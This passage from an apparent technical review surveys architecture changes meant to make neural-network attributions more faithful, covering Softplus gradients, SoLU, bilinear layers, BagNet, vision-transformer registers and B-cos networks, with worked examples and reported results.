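Mehrpanah, Gamba and colleagues (2025), in *On the Complexity-Faithfulness Trade-off of Gradient-Based Explanations*, looked at how grainy a single map is. Any image is a sum of waves, from low-frequency ones that vary slowly across the picture to high-frequency ones that alternate from pixel to pixel. If S(ω) is the share of a map's power at frequency ω, then its expected frequency is

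EF = ∫ ω S(ω) dω

For example, a map with 80% of its power at frequency 1 and 20% at frequency 10 has an expected frequency of 2.8. An even split raises this to 5.5. Mehrpanah and colleagues first replaced each pixel's gradient with its rank within the map, so the gradients' overall size would not matter, and averaged the results over 1,000 images.

The theory predicts that smoothing the ReLU makes a network depend less on sharp changes in its input, which lowers the expected frequency of its gradient maps. The proof assumes that neighbouring pixels are strongly correlated, as they are in photographs. It also replaces the network with a simplified model from the theory of very wide networks, so the experiments matter more than usual.

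The second measure, the explanation gap, concerns methods such as SmoothGrad, which clean up a map by explaining a smoother function than the network itself. If f is the network and f̃ is the function that the method in effect describes, the gap is

G = ∫ ‖∇f(x) − ∇f̃(x)‖² dx

over the training data. Since f̃ is usually unavailable, Mehrpanah and colleagues estimated the gap by the difference between the expected frequencies of the method's map and the plain gradient. They compared a small convolutional ReLU network with one that used Softplus with β = 0.9, both trained on Imagenette, a ten-class subset of ImageNet. All values below are multiplied by 10,000.

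| Method | ReLU: expected frequency | ReLU: gap | Softplus: expected frequency | Softplus: gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient | 0.390 | 0 | 0.202 | 0 |
| SmoothGrad | 0.286 | 0.104 | 0.196 | 0.005 |
| Grad-CAM | 0.293 | 0.097 | 0.177 | 0.025 |
| Guided backpropagation | 0.300 | 0.090 | 0.202 | 0.000 |
| Integrated Gradients | 0.396 | 0.007 | 0.205 | 0.003 |

Replacing ReLU with Softplus nearly halved the expected frequency of the plain gradient, a larger reduction than any of the clean-up methods achieved on the ReLU network. SmoothGrad reduced it hardly any further on the Softplus network. The zero for guided backpropagation on that network is less impressive than it looks, because the method works by altering how ReLUs pass the gradient back and probably just returns the plain gradient when there are none.

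The estimated gap is a weak measure of faithfulness. It compares two averages that do not change when a map is shifted, which Mehrpanah and colleagues count as an advantage. But a method that moved every score 50 pixels to the left would have a gap of about zero while marking the wrong part of the image. The plain gradient also has a gap of zero by definition, even where saturation makes it fail.

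### Where the prediction holds less well

ReLU networks learn faster, so Mehrpanah and colleagues stopped training the Imagenette networks at 60% validation accuracy to compare networks that performed equally well. When they removed this cap and trained for about 200 epochs, the smoother networks ended with lower accuracy. Sharper activation functions still produced grainier maps, but the trend was less clear. The drop from 0.390 to 0.202 was therefore measured in weak classifiers, and it could be smaller in fully trained networks.

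Batch normalization also made the maps considerably grainier, with both ReLU and Softplus. This may be because it creates more borders where ReLUs switch on or off. Balduzzi and colleagues found that without batch normalization, many ReLUs deep in an untrained network were either always on or always off, and so behaved linearly. With it, most were on for about half the inputs.

Skip connections made the maps slightly grainier and depth barely affected them, which seems to contradict Balduzzi and colleagues' work on shattered gradients. However, they compared gradients at different inputs, while expected frequency compares neighbouring pixels within one map. Their networks were also untrained. Mehrpanah and colleagues leave the disagreement over skip connections for future research.

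In the vision transformer ViT-B/16, GELU gave a slightly higher expected frequency than ReLU, although it should have given a lower one because it is smooth. Mehrpanah and colleagues trained one version with each activation function on Imagenette and measured 0.248 for GELU and 0.239 for ReLU. They suggest that their simplified model of a network does not fit transformers. The difference is only 4%, and initialization visibly affected the results for the small networks, so this is better evidence that the activation function matters little in a transformer than that GELU makes it noisier.

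### Relying less on fine detail, or hiding it

An attribution map can be smooth because the network's output depends little on fine detail, or because the attribution method has averaged the detail away. Averaging can hide how strongly the output responds to small changes. For example, the function F(x) = x + 0.1 sin(100x) is a straight line with a fine ripple. Its slope at x = 0 is 11, while its average slope over a wider range is about 1. Moving x from 0 to 1 raises the output by 0.95, close to the estimate of 1 from the average slope. Moving x from 0 to 0.01 raises the output by 0.094. The exact slope gives an estimate of 0.11 for this step, and the average slope gives only 0.01.

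An averaged slope is a good guide to the effect of large changes to the input, but it hides the function's sensitivity to small ones. It would mislead someone checking whether an attacker could alter a decision with a tiny change. If training had instead produced F(x) = x, the slope would be 1 everywhere and there would be no ripple to hide. Training with Softplus is meant to prevent the ripple. The 2019 method of Dombrowski and colleagues leaves it in the network, because it replaces ReLU with Softplus only while computing the explanation.

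Averaging can still make an explanation more faithful by some measures. Yeh, Hsieh and colleagues (2019), in *On the (In)fidelity and Sensitivity of Explanations*, define the infidelity of an attribution Φ as

E[(I · Φ − (F(x) − F(x − I)))²]

where I is a random, substantial change to the input. This is the average squared error when Φ predicts the effect of the change. On handwritten digits, SmoothGrad reduced the infidelity of the gradient from 4.12 to 1.84, and also made it much more stable. On ImageNet, the infidelity of the version multiplied by the input barely moved, from 0.25 to 0.24. Yeh and colleagues proved that smoothing lowers infidelity under certain conditions, mainly that the explanation varies much more than the network's output does.

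Their study with 16 people suggests that the improvement may be of little practical use. Participants saw captioned pictures of birds and frogs with attribution maps, and had to say whether the classifier relied on the picture or the caption. They were right 47% of the time with plain gradients and 50% with SmoothGrad, no better than guessing. With a map designed to minimize infidelity when half the image was removed, they were right 88% of the time.

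Comparisons between networks also show that smoother gradients don't always come with more faithful attributions. On ImageNet, Mehrpanah and colleagues found that ViT-B/16 had a smoother gradient than ResNet-50, with an expected frequency of 0.222 compared with 0.263. But in the deletion tests of Hesse and colleagues, the transformer's attributions were less faithful than the ResNet's. Batch normalization worsened both properties, since adding it made the maps grainier and removing it improved the deletion scores. Neither Dombrowski and colleagues nor Mehrpanah and colleagues deleted parts of an image to test whether Softplus networks have more faithful attributions. Running the in-domain single-deletion score (IDSDS) on ReLU and Softplus networks of equal accuracy would test this directly.

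### SoLU

Researchers have also changed the activation function in language models to make individual neurons easier to interpret. Knowing exactly how much a neuron added to a logit is of little use if the neuron responds to several unrelated things. One explanation for such neurons is the superposition hypothesis, which holds that a network represents more features than it has neurons by spreading each feature over several neurons.

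Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022), in *Softmax Linear Units*, tried to discourage this in models trained at the AI company Anthropic. They replaced GELU with

SoLU(x) = x · softmax(x)

where softmax turns a layer's values into positive shares that sum to 1, with most going to the largest values. The list (4, 0, 0, 0) passes through almost unchanged, while (1, 1, 1, 1) shrinks to ¼ in every position. A feature therefore keeps its strength only if it sits on one neuron or a few.

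SoLU alone made a model perform like one 30% to 50% smaller. With an extra layer normalization after SoLU, models of up to 50 billion parameters performed like ordinary models 0.95 to 1.05 times their size, and training slowed by less than 1%.

To test interpretability, some of the researchers read text that strongly activated a neuron, without knowing which model the neuron came from. They had one or two minutes to find a single rule that covered at least 80% of the strongest activations. In models with 1 to 40 layers, they succeeded for about 60% of SoLU neurons and 35% of ordinary ones. In the largest model, with 64 layers, they succeeded for 42% and 33%. That difference could be due to chance, since they tested only 60 neurons per model. A 16-layer model with the extra normalization but without SoLU scored about halfway between the ordinary and SoLU models, so SoLU explains only part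 of the gain.

The normalization that recovered performance also worked against SoLU's purpose, because its rescaling restores features that SoLU had shrunk. Elhage and colleagues examined one neuron that seemed to respond to "left" and "right", and found many more unrelated responses after the normalization than before it, especially weak ones. They concluded that SoLU probably makes some features easier to see and hides others. They later added a note saying they had become more pessimistic about their test, because a neuron with one clear meaning when it responds strongly may have others when it responds weakly. An attribution to a "left and right" neuron could therefore have the correct value but the wrong label.

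### Bilinear layers

Many current language models use gated layers, which compute two lists from the same input, pass one through an activation function and multiply the lists entry by entry. A bilinear layer leaves out the activation function:

g(x) = (Wx) ⊙ (Vx)

Sharkey proposed in 2023 that such layers would be easier to interpret, and *Weight-based Decomposition* (2024) gave an early demonstration. Pearce, Dooms and colleagues (2024), in *Bilinear MLPs enable weight-based mechanistic interpretability*, developed the method further. Each entry of g is a product (w · x)(v · x), so the layer's output in any chosen direction, such as the logit of one class, is a weighted sum of products of pairs of inputs. A symmetric matrix Q holds all the weights, and its eigenvectors vᵢ and eigenvalues λᵢ give

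output = xᵀQx = Σᵢ λᵢ (vᵢ · x)²

For the product x₁x₂, the eigenvalues are ½ and −½, and the eigenvectors are (1, 1)/√2 and (1, −1)/√2. At (3, 1), the first term is 4 and the second is −1, and they sum to the correct output, 3. The decomposition is exact for every input, and researchers can compute it from the weights without running the model on any data. However, it assigns the output to patterns in the input rather than to single inputs, so it doesn't settle how to divide x₁x₂ between x₁ and x₂.

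Keeping only a few eigenvectors per class lowered accuracy on handwritten digits by about 0.01%. Pearce and colleagues also trained a bilinear network on a puzzle from an interpretability challenge, in which the label depended on whether an image resembled one particular handwritten 1 or its negative. One eigenvalue was large, and its eigenvector alone was enough to do the task. Earlier researchers had needed the training data and a hint to solve the original puzzle, but they worked with a different architecture. In a small language model, the weights revealed a circuit that reverses the sentiment of the next word after "not".

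Bilinear layers appear to sacrifice little capability. Pearce and colleagues cite earlier work in which bilinear layers outperformed ReLU layers in language models and did almost as well as SwiGLU, the gated design in Llama. In their own comparison, bilinear models matched the loss of SwiGLU models given the same training time and were slightly worse given the same data.

The exactness applies to one layer at a time. A stack of L bilinear layers can multiply up to 2ᴸ inputs together, which gives too many products to list. A language model also has attention and normalization between the layers. The language-model analysis also relied on features from sparse dictionary learning, a post-hoc method that approximates the model's activations.

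Schug (2026), in *Sparsely gated tiny linear experts*, removed the activation function from a different design and found that performance improved. For each token, a gating network selects 8 neurons from a very large pool and adds up their outputs:

output = Σᵢ gᵢ · wᵢ (vᵢ · z)

where z is the layer's input, gᵢ is the weight given to neuron i, and vᵢ and wᵢ are its input and output weights. In a model with 1.2 billion parameters, perplexity (the exponential of the loss, so lower is better) was 18.19. Adding an activation function to the neurons raised it to between 20.64 and 21.09. With equal training compute, models with these layers also did well against ones with ordinary and gated layers, at sizes up to 4 billion parameters.

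Once the gating weights are fixed, each token passes through a linear layer, where attribution is exact. But the gating weights also depend on the token, so holding them fixed leaves out part of the token's influence, as freezing a normalization scale does. A small change to the input can also replace one selected neuron with another and make the output jump, whereas with ReLU only the gradient can jump. Schug tested interpretability only in a four-layer model trained on children's stories, where tokens with similar roles, such as characters' names, tended to use similar sets of neurons.

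## Patch-based receptive fields

Even with a different activation function, a network can still combine evidence from opposite corners of an image, and then no single score can fully describe what one region contributed. Limiting how much of the image each unit can use addresses this more directly. The receptive field of a unit is the part of the input that can affect its value. In a first layer of 3 × 3 convolutions, each unit has a receptive field of 3 × 3 pixels. A second such layer combines neighbouring units of the first, so its units depend on 5 × 5 pixels. Layers that skip positions widen the field faster, and near the top of a ResNet-50 it covers most or all of the image.

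### BagNet

In *Approximating CNNs with Bag-of-local-Features models works surprisingly well on ImageNet*, Brendel and Bethge (2019) kept the receptive field small by replacing many of ResNet-50's 3 × 3 convolutions with 1 × 1 convolutions, which process each position separately. In the resulting network, BagNet, each unit of the last convolutional layer depends on a patch of 9 × 9, 17 × 17 or 33 × 33 pixels, depending on the version. A 33 × 33 patch covers about 2% of the image.

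BagNet turns each patch into a list of 2,048 numbers and applies the same linear classifier to every list, which gives the patch a score for each class. It then averages the scores over all N patches:

F(x) = (1/N) Σₚ sₚ

where sₚ is the score of patch p for the class in question. Suppose that an image has three patches, with scores of 6, 1 and −1. The logit is 6/3 = 2, and the patches contribute 2, ⅓ and −⅓. These contributions are exact. Replacing the first patch with one that scores 0 lowers the logit by 2, whatever the other two contain.

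An ordinary ResNet-50 also averages over positions before a linear classifier, so we can split its logit into a sum in the same way. But there the score at each position may depend on the whole image, so the sum does not show which pixels the evidence came from. (BagNet's patches overlap, so its contributions are strictly independent only for changes to the image that lie more than one patch width apart.)

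With 17-pixel patches, BagNet reached a top-5 accuracy of 80.5% on ImageNet, about the same as AlexNet. With 33-pixel patches it reached 87.6%, compared with 90.4% for the VGG-16 in the bias experiments. BagNet is slower than ResNet-50, processing about 155 images per second compared with 570, because it keeps its feature grids at a higher resolution.

The patch scores can reveal that a model relies on unexpected parts of an image. For the tench, a large fish, the highest-scoring patches often showed fingers against a greenish background, because people hold the fish up for the photograph. BagNet-33 classified a picture labelled "cleaver" as "Granny Smith", and its top patches were the apple-like edges of sliced cucumber. VGG-16 also misclassified this picture.

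### Why BagNet scores so well

Hesse and colleagues also tested BagNet-33 with the in-domain single-deletion score (IDSDS), deleting 16 squares of each image one at a time.

| Network | Best IDSDS | Top-1 accuracy | After fine-tuning for the test | After fine-tuning, most damaging square deleted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BagNet-33 | 0.797 | 64.21% | 68.37% | 55.21% |
| ResNet-50 | 0.255 | 76.12% | 76.92% | 53.97% |

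BagNet's result of 0.797 is high largely because of how the network and the test are designed. BagNet adds up the scores of image patches, so deleting a square lowers the logit by roughly the sum of the scores in that square minus what blank patches would score. Blank patches all score about the same, so subtracting their scores barely affects the ranking. The result is probably below 1 because many 33-pixel patches straddle the edge of a deleted square, and the score of a half-deleted patch is hard to predict. The result therefore confirms that the network works as designed, but it is weak evidence about whether BagNet's decisions are easier to understand in other respects.

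BagNet is 11.9 percentage points less accurate than ResNet-50 before fine-tuning and 8.6 points less accurate after. Fine-tuning improved BagNet by 4.2 points and ResNet-50 by only 0.8, perhaps because BagNet's original training, which used standard settings, had stopped too early. The smaller gap may therefore be the fairer estimate. When the most damaging square is deleted, BagNet is slightly more accurate than ResNet-50.

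Brendel and Bethge masked separate squares of an image one at a time, added up the changes in the logit, and compared the total with the change from masking all the squares together. For BagNet, the two values must agree if the squares are far enough apart. In VGG-16, parts of the image more than 30 pixels apart interacted little, while deeper and more accurate networks showed stronger interactions. This fits the IDSDS results for ordinary networks and helps explain why VGG-16 scored above ResNet-50 and why scores fell with depth.

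BagNet's maps predicted which regions mattered to other networks. When Brendel and Bethge masked the 100 small squares that BagNet-33 ranked highest, ResNet-50's average probability for its leading class was 0.29, compared with 0.49 when they masked the squares chosen by Integrated Gradients (IG) computed on ResNet-50 itself. This is weak evidence, because the networks were not trained on masked images and the test may favour smoother maps.

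### Inside the patch and between patches

BagNet does not show why a patch scored 6. A 33 × 33 colour patch contains 3,267 numbers, which pass through a deep network with its own activation functions and normalization. Finding out which pixels in the patch mattered requires a post-hoc method, with all the problems described in earlier sections. IDSDS cannot detect errors at this scale because it only compares totals for whole squares.

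The design also discards relations between distant parts. In Brendel and Bethge's example, an image of five unconnected wheels would give BagNet more evidence for a bicycle than a photograph of a bicycle, because the network ignores whether a frame and saddle are also present. No version of BagNet could learn to tell whether a cup in one corner is larger than a cup in another.

Classifying ImageNet images rarely requires this kind of comparison. When Brendel and Bethge scrambled photographs with an algorithm that keeps local textures but destroys overall shapes, VGG-16's accuracy fell only from 90.1% to 79.4%, although people find many of the scrambled images hard to recognize. A small receptive field would therefore probably reduce accuracy more on tasks that depend on layout than it does for BagNet on ImageNet.

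### Why patches alone do not make a transformer local

The patches of the vision transformer ViT-B/16 are only 16 pixels wide, smaller than BagNet-33's, and each becomes a token. But in every attention layer, token i receives

oᵢ = Σⱼ aᵢⱼvⱼ

where vⱼ is information from token j and the weights aᵢⱼ are positive, sum to 1 and depend on the image. After one such layer, every token's receptive field is the whole image.

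Suppose patch A holds 4 units of evidence for a class and patch B holds none. An early layer copies half of A's evidence to B's token, so the tokens hold 4 and 2 units. If the last layer attends only to B's token, a map of its attention weights highlights B, although all the evidence came from A. This mixing of evidence between tokens is one plausible reason for ViT-B/16's low IDSDS on ImageNet.

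Shi, Yu and Yang (2026), in *Vision Transformers Need More Than Registers*, found signs of such copying in a ViT-B/16. They measured how similar each patch's final token was to the class token, an extra token that collects information for the classifier. The most similar patches lay mostly in the background. Masking more than half of the image, starting with those patches, did not reduce accuracy, while masking the least similar patches reduced it sharply. They conclude that information about the object spreads to background tokens during training.

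### Register tokens

In large vision transformers, a few tokens also take on extreme values. In *Vision Transformers Need Registers*, Darcet, Oquab and colleagues (2023) studied DINOv2, a family of models trained on images without labels. In the largest model, about 2% of the patch tokens had roughly ten times the usual norm (vector length). These tokens received much of the attention and appeared as bright specks on attention maps, usually in plain background.

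Darcet and colleagues then tested what the tokens contained. A simple classifier could recover a patch's position from 41.7% of normal tokens but only 22.8% of high-norm ones. But when they used a single token to identify the model of an aircraft, high-norm tokens gave 79.1% accuracy and normal ones 17.1%. The network seems to reuse tokens from uninformative patches to store information about the whole image.

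Adding register tokens, which belong to no patch and which the network discards at the end, eliminated the high-norm patch tokens. Accuracy on ImageNet stayed at 84.7% for a network trained with labels, fell from 78.2% to 78.1% for one trained on captions, and rose from 84.3% to 84.8% for DINOv2. Four registers increase computation by less than 2%.

Baxevanakis, Karageorgis and colleagues (2026) confirmed in *Do All Vision Transformers Need Registers?* that registers clean up DINOv2's attention maps, and measured accuracy gains of 0.4 to 0.7 points across four model sizes. They also found high-norm tokens in some small models, and bright specks on attention maps at tokens with ordinary norms.

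A similar repair works on finished models without retraining. Jiang, Dravid and colleagues (2025), in *Vision Transformers Don't Need Trained Registers*, traced the high-norm tokens in one model to fewer than ten neurons. They added an empty token and moved those neurons' activity to it, which cleaned the maps and left DINOv2's accuracy at 86.3%. Another model lost about 20% of its accuracy when they set the activity to zero instead, so the network needs those values to be stored somewhere.

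A cleaner map may still be a misleading one. With registers, the last attention layer gives the class token

Σ over patches aᵢvᵢ + Σ over registers aⱼvⱼ

and the attention map shows only the weights in the first sum. Lappe and Giese (2025), in *Register and [CLS] tokens yield a decoupling of local and global features*, computed the output from each sum alone. In DINOv2 models with 21 and 86 million parameters, the patch part closely matched the full output. The match broke down in the two larger models, and in the largest, with 1.1 billion parameters, the register part was the better match. For one image with an especially clean map, the patch part had a cosine similarity of −0.0092 with the full output, which means that the two were unrelated. Most images were less extreme.

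Removing the registers does not solve this, because the largest model without them mostly carries its class token over from the previous layer. Lappe and Giese recommend building models with neither registers nor a class token in the hidden layers. Model designers have generally not adopted this recommendation so far, and *ViT-5* (2026), an updated transformer design, includes four registers by default. Even in the small models, a close match shows only that the output comes from the final patch tokens, which have already exchanged information in every earlier layer.

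Registers also don't remove the background bias. Shi and colleagues measured how often the patch most similar to the class token lay inside a box around the object. The rate was 42.7% for an ordinary vision transformer, 41.5% with registers and 68.4% for a ResNet. They raised the rate to 55.1% by building the class token only from selected patch tokens, which had little effect on accuracy in related experiments. But the selected tokens can still contain information from elsewhere, and a box test measures plausibility more than faithfulness.

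### Limiting the mixing itself

A simple way to restrict mixing is to let tokens attend only to others in a small window. When Shi and colleagues did this in four layers of a small vision transformer, accuracy fell from 72.3% to 71.7%, and the box rate rose from 50.1% to 52.1%. With windows in every layer, accuracy fell to 63.9% and the box rate rose to 59.8%.

*Disentangling Visual Transformers* (Jeanneret, Simon and Jurie, 2025) introduces the Hindered Transformer (HiT), which comes closer to BagNet. Its patch tokens never attend to each other. The class token collects information from them at every layer and skips the MLPs, whose nonlinear processing would blend the patches. The logit is then a sum of contributions from each patch at each layer, with the constants divided equally among the patches.

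On ImageNet, the larger HiT reached 71.5% accuracy, compared with 81.1% for DeiT-B, a standard transformer. Averaging neighbouring tokens between some layers raised HiT's accuracy to 75.0% but made the map coarser. In a test that restored an image's regions in order of attribution, HiT's own map scored 0.57 and Grad-CAM on the same network scored 0.49, where higher is better.

HiT's contributions sum to the logit, but unlike BagNet's, they do not predict how deleting a patch changes the logit, because the attention weights depend on all the patches. For example, if the earlier scores of 6, 1 and −1 have weights of ½, ¼ and ¼, the logit is 3 and the second patch contributes +¼. Deleting that patch increases the other weights to ⅔ and ⅓, so the logit rises to 3.67 even though the patch's contribution was positive.

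Murphy (2026), in *From independent patches to coordinated attention*, made mixing measurable instead of forbidding it. Each of the 36 attention heads in a small transformer had to send its output through a noisy channel, and training minimized

classification loss + β · (information sent through all channels)

A larger β penalizes communication more heavily. On 100 ImageNet classes, accuracy was 69.2% without attention and 78.2% for the unmodified network. Sending about one nat (1.4 bits) for every ten patches recovered 1 to 2 points of the difference, and sending one nat per patch recovered about 2 more.

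At the highest penalty, only one head stayed active. It seemed to indicate for each patch whether similar patches appeared elsewhere, and its signal grew when Murphy pasted more copies of a patch into an image. Networks close to full accuracy used all 36 heads, and Murphy acknowledges that these remain much harder to interpret.

The design in *Two-stage Vision Transformers and Hard Masking offer Robust Object Representations* (Aniraj, Dantas et al., 2025) loses much less accuracy because it restricts which patches are used but lets those patches exchange information freely. A first transformer processes the whole image and selects the patches that belong to the object. A second transformer classifies the image from those patches alone, with every attention weight to or from the other patches set to zero. Masking at the input matters because tokens in a deep layer would already contain information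 from the background.

This network reached 84.3% accuracy on ImageNet, compared with 84.6% for a DINOv2 model of the same size. Replacing matching backgrounds with random ones lowered its accuracy by 2.4 points, compared with 6.0 for DINOv2. Pixels outside the selected region can affect the answer only by changing which region is selected. The outline of that region may also carry information about the class, as the shape of a mask does in remove-and-retrain tests. Within the region, attribution is as difficult as in any other transformer.

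## Networks that align weights with inputs

BagNet makes attribution easier by limiting which pixels each unit can use. *B-cos Networks* (Böhle, Fritz and Schiele, 2022) leaves the receptive field unchanged and replaces every neuron's weighted sum with a calculation that produces a large output only when the input points in nearly the same direction as the neuron's weights.

### The B-cos layer

An ordinary neuron without a bias computes w · x, which equals ‖w‖ ‖x‖ cos θ, where ‖·‖ is the length of a vector and θ is the angle between the input and the weights. A B-cos neuron scales its weights to length 1, written ŵ, and multiplies the sum by a further power of the cosine:

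B-cos(x) = (ŵ · x) · |cos θ|^(B−1)

The designer chooses B before training, and for images it is usually 2. With B = 1 the extra factor disappears and the neuron is linear.

A linear neuron with weights (1, 0) outputs 3 for the input (3, 4) and 5 for the input (5, 0), although both inputs have length 5. A B-cos neuron with the same weights and B = 2 multiplies each of these outputs by the cosine of the angle between the weights and the input. The cosine is 3/5 = 0.6 for the first input and 1 for the second, so the outputs are 3 × 0.6 = 1.8 and 5 × 1 = 5. A B-cos neuron can never output more than the length of its input, and it reaches that limit only when the input and the weights point in the same direction. A linear neuron has no such limit, and with weights (10, 0) it outputs 30 for (3, 4), even though the angle is the same as before.

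When B is above 1, the layer is already nonlinear, so the network needs no activation function. Böhle and colleagues often computed two B-cos outputs per neuron and passed on the larger, which raised accuracy on CIFAR-10 from 91.5% to 93.2%.

### One matrix for the whole network

For any given input, the cosine factor is just a number. The neuron then acts like a linear one with the weights |cos θ|^(B−1) ŵ. At (3, 4) these are (0.6, 0), so the two inputs contribute 1.8 and 0. A whole layer acts like a matrix W̃, and a network of L layers computes

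F(x) = W̃_L(a_L) · … · W̃₂(a₂) · W̃₁(x) · x = W(x) · x

where aₗ is the input to layer l. Multiplying the matrices together gives a single matrix W(x) with one row per class. The contribution of input i to a class is the entry for i in that row times xᵢ, and the contributions add up to the logit. Böhle and colleagues call this property dynamic linearity, because the matrix depends on the input.

Suppose two first-layer neurons have weights (1, 0) and (0, 1). With B = 2, they turn the input (3, 4) into (1.8, 3.2). An output neuron whose weights are (0.6, 0.8) has a cosine of 0.991 between its weights and that vector, so it outputs 3.61. The combined weight is 0.6 × 0.6 × 0.991 = 0.357 for the first input and 0.8 × 0.8 × 0.991 = 0.634 for the second. Their contributions are therefore 1.07 and 2.54, which sum to 3.61. For a real network, software computes the combined weights in one backward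 pass by holding the cosine factors fixed.

The contributions sum to the full logit only if the network has no biases, including those in normalization layers. Böhle, Singh and colleagues (2023), in *B-cos Alignment for Inherently Interpretable CNNs and Vision Transformers*, showed how such networks can still use normalization and attention. Both multiply their inputs by factors that depend on the input, such as 1/σ or the attention weights, and these factors can become part of W(x). In vision transformers, the image's contributions still do not account for the whole logit, because part of it comes from the learned position codes added to each patch.

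B-cos networks also encode each pixel's colour as six values, (r, g, b, 1−r, 1−g, 1−b). A black pixel becomes (0, 0, 0, 1, 1, 1), so it can receive attribution. When black is encoded as (0, 0, 0), Input×Gradient and Integrated Gradients (IG) with a black baseline always assign it zero attribution.

### Why the weights come to resemble the input

The output of a ReLU network without biases can also be written exactly as W(x)x, where x is the input and W(x) is the gradient of the output with respect to x. But this matrix usually looks like noise, because a linear neuron's weights only have to separate the classes.

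For example, a neuron that separates (3, 4) from (3, 0) can use the weights (0, 1), since only the second number differs. If the other class is at (0, 4) instead, it can use the weights (1, 0). The class of interest is the same in both tasks, but the two sets of weights are orthogonal. With a large B, the best weights in both tasks lie close to (0.6, 0.8), the direction of (3, 4), because any other direction sharply reduces the output for the correct class. Böhle and colleagues found that, as B increased, the weights for two small classification problems that shared one class converged to the same solution.

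Training also favors alignment in deep networks, because the loss rewards a high logit for the correct class, and the logit can reach its upper limit only if the neurons in every layer align with their inputs. This argument is weaker for later B-cos networks. Arya, Rao and colleagues (2024) pointed out in *B-cosification* that a normalization layer cancels any change in the length of the weights before it, so scaling those weights to length 1 makes no difference. They left the weights in their own networks unscaled and still obtained readable maps, which suggests that the cosine factor matters more than the limit on the weights.

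Even in aligned networks, convolutions that skip positions to shrink an image leave a grid pattern in W(x). *Faithful, Interpretable Chest X-ray Diagnosis with Artifact-free B-cos Networks* (2025) traces this pattern to the way the layer samples its input. The pattern faithfully reflects the network's calculation, but it makes the map of a scan harder to read. Changing the network's downsampling fixes this, whereas blurring the map afterwards would hide something the network does.

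### Accuracy and attribution on ImageNet

The first B-cos networks, which had no normalization layers, lost little or no accuracy on ImageNet. VGG-11 gained 0.6 percentage points, while ResNet-34, DenseNet-121 and Inception V3 lost between 1.1 and 1.9. These B-cos networks took up to 60% longer to train and run than ordinary networks of the same size. With normalization, a B-cos ResNet-50 reached 75.9% accuracy, compared with 76.1% for the ordinary one, and the strongest B-cos networks passed 80% after longer training.

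Böhle and colleagues found that the built-in maps scored close to the maximum on the grid pointing game and beat every post-hoc method they tried, on both B-cos and ordinary networks. Arya and colleagues measured 87.4% for a B-cos ResNet-18 on grids of nine images, where an evenly spread map would score 11%. The same calculation gave 21.4% for an ordinary ResNet-18.

B-cos networks have a much smaller lead on the in-domain single-deletion score (IDSDS). Hesse and colleagues measured 0.314 for the B-cos ResNet-50, compared with at most 0.255 for post-hoc methods on an ordinary ResNet-50. In You's rerun of the test, an ordinary VGG-16 explained with IG scored 0.494, so choosing an older architecture raised the score more than aligning the weights did.

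The grid test and IDSDS measure different things. A map does well on the grid if it places its positive values in the correct ninth of the image, regardless of how it orders the patches within that area. IDSDS ranks 16 patches of a single photograph, many of which may show parts of the same object or of a background with little effect on the network's output. Böhle and colleagues smoothed most maps with a 15 × 15 pixel window before scoring the grid, so that negative values could cancel nearby positive ones. For vision transformers, they moved a window of normal image size across the grid, which limits how far evidence can spread between the images.

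Removing a patch also does not just subtract its contribution in W(x) from the output, because removing it changes the cosine factors throughout the network and so changes the matrix. BagNet largely avoids this problem, but a B-cos ResNet-50 does not, because it combines evidence from the whole image.

The B-cos network also loses more accuracy than the ordinary ResNet-50 when part of an image is missing, although the two are almost equally accurate on intact images. In the deletion test after fine-tuning, deleting the most damaging patch lowers the B-cos network's accuracy from 75.8% to 38.3%, a drop of 38 points, compared with 23 for the ResNet-50. Fine-tuning improved the B-cos network's accuracy on images with a missing patch by only 4 points, compared with 12 for the ResNet-50. It may therefore not have fully adapted the B-cos network to such images, which would make the network's IDSDS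 harder to interpret.

The matrix can be computed for internal neurons as well as for classes. In one layer of a B-cos DenseNet-121, Böhle and colleagues found neurons that responded to wheels, faces or eyes despite changes in colour, size and pose. Several others responded to watermarks, which can help a network predict the class if they appear mainly in photographs of certain classes.

### Converting finished networks

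Training a large network from scratch to get better attributions takes a lot of compute, so Arya and colleagues looked for a way to convert networks that were already trained. They first rewrote an ordinary network as a B-cos network with B = 1. The first layer of a B-cos network takes six colour values: r, g, b and their complements. The rewritten layer applies half of each original weight to the colour and minus half to its complement. After normalization the complements are the negatives of the originals, so the sums do not change. The ReLUs stay in place, and at this point the network computes the same outputs as before.

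The next step changed the network's behaviour by setting B to 2 and all biases to zero at once. The network was then trained for up to 90 epochs so that it could recover. Raising B gradually was no better. Removing the biases raised the localization score of a converted ResNet-18 from 47.2% to 87.6%.

| Network | Original accuracy | B-cos from scratch | Converted |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-18 | 69.8% | 68.7% | 71.5% |
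| ResNet-50, older weights | 76.1% | 75.9% | 76.5% |
| ResNet-50, newer weights | 80.9% | 75.9% | 77.3% |
| DenseNet-121 | 74.4% | 73.6% | 76.3% |
| ViT-B | 75.3% | 74.4% | 75.3% |
| ViT-L with convolutional first layers | 77.9% | 77.8% | 77.1% |

Across 12 networks, converting an ordinary trained network to a B-cos network gave 2.5 points more accuracy on average than training a B-cos network from scratch, and reached the same accuracy about five times faster. Five converted networks were also more accurate than their originals, but they had received extra training, so this does not show that alignment improves accuracy. The newer ResNet-50 weights came from a longer and better training procedure, and conversion lost 3.6 of the accuracy points that procedure had gained. B-cos networks may therefore nearly match ordinary networks only when the ordinary ones have had standard training.

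Arya and colleagues also converted a version of CLIP, a network that matches images with text. They trained the converted network to reproduce the original's image representations, using either ImageNet or a collection of captioned pictures. The converted network was less accurate than the original at classifying images into categories it had not been trained on, but more accurate than a B-cos network with one added layer trained to imitate CLIP.

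Its maps were diffuse at first. They became sharp when the researchers instead explained a weighted average of image regions that gave more weight to those most similar to the text. CLIP uses a different representation to match images with text, so the sharper maps explain something other than that match.

### Language models

Wang, Rao and colleagues (2025), in *B-cos LM*, converted three BERT-family text classifiers (BERT, DistilBERT and RoBERTa) while training them on their tasks. They removed the biases and the activation functions in the final classifier, set B to 1.5, and trained each model for five epochs. On film reviews, the B-cos BERT reached its best validation result in half as many training steps as the ordinary BERT, but its accuracy was 89.9% instead of 94.1%. Accuracy fell by about one point on news topics and about two on hate speech.

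Another 20 epochs of general training on Wikipedia before the task raised accuracy on the film reviews to 91.8%. This took about 37,000 steps in total, ten times as many as the basic conversion.

The main test of faithfulness masks the words with the highest attributions and measures how far the probability of the predicted class falls. The table shows this fall in percentage points, averaged over masks covering 10% to 90% of the words.

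| Task | Ordinary BERT, best post-hoc method | B-cos BERT, best post-hoc method | B-cos BERT, built-in attribution |
|---|---|---|---|
| News topics | 52.2 | 58.0 | 64.2 |
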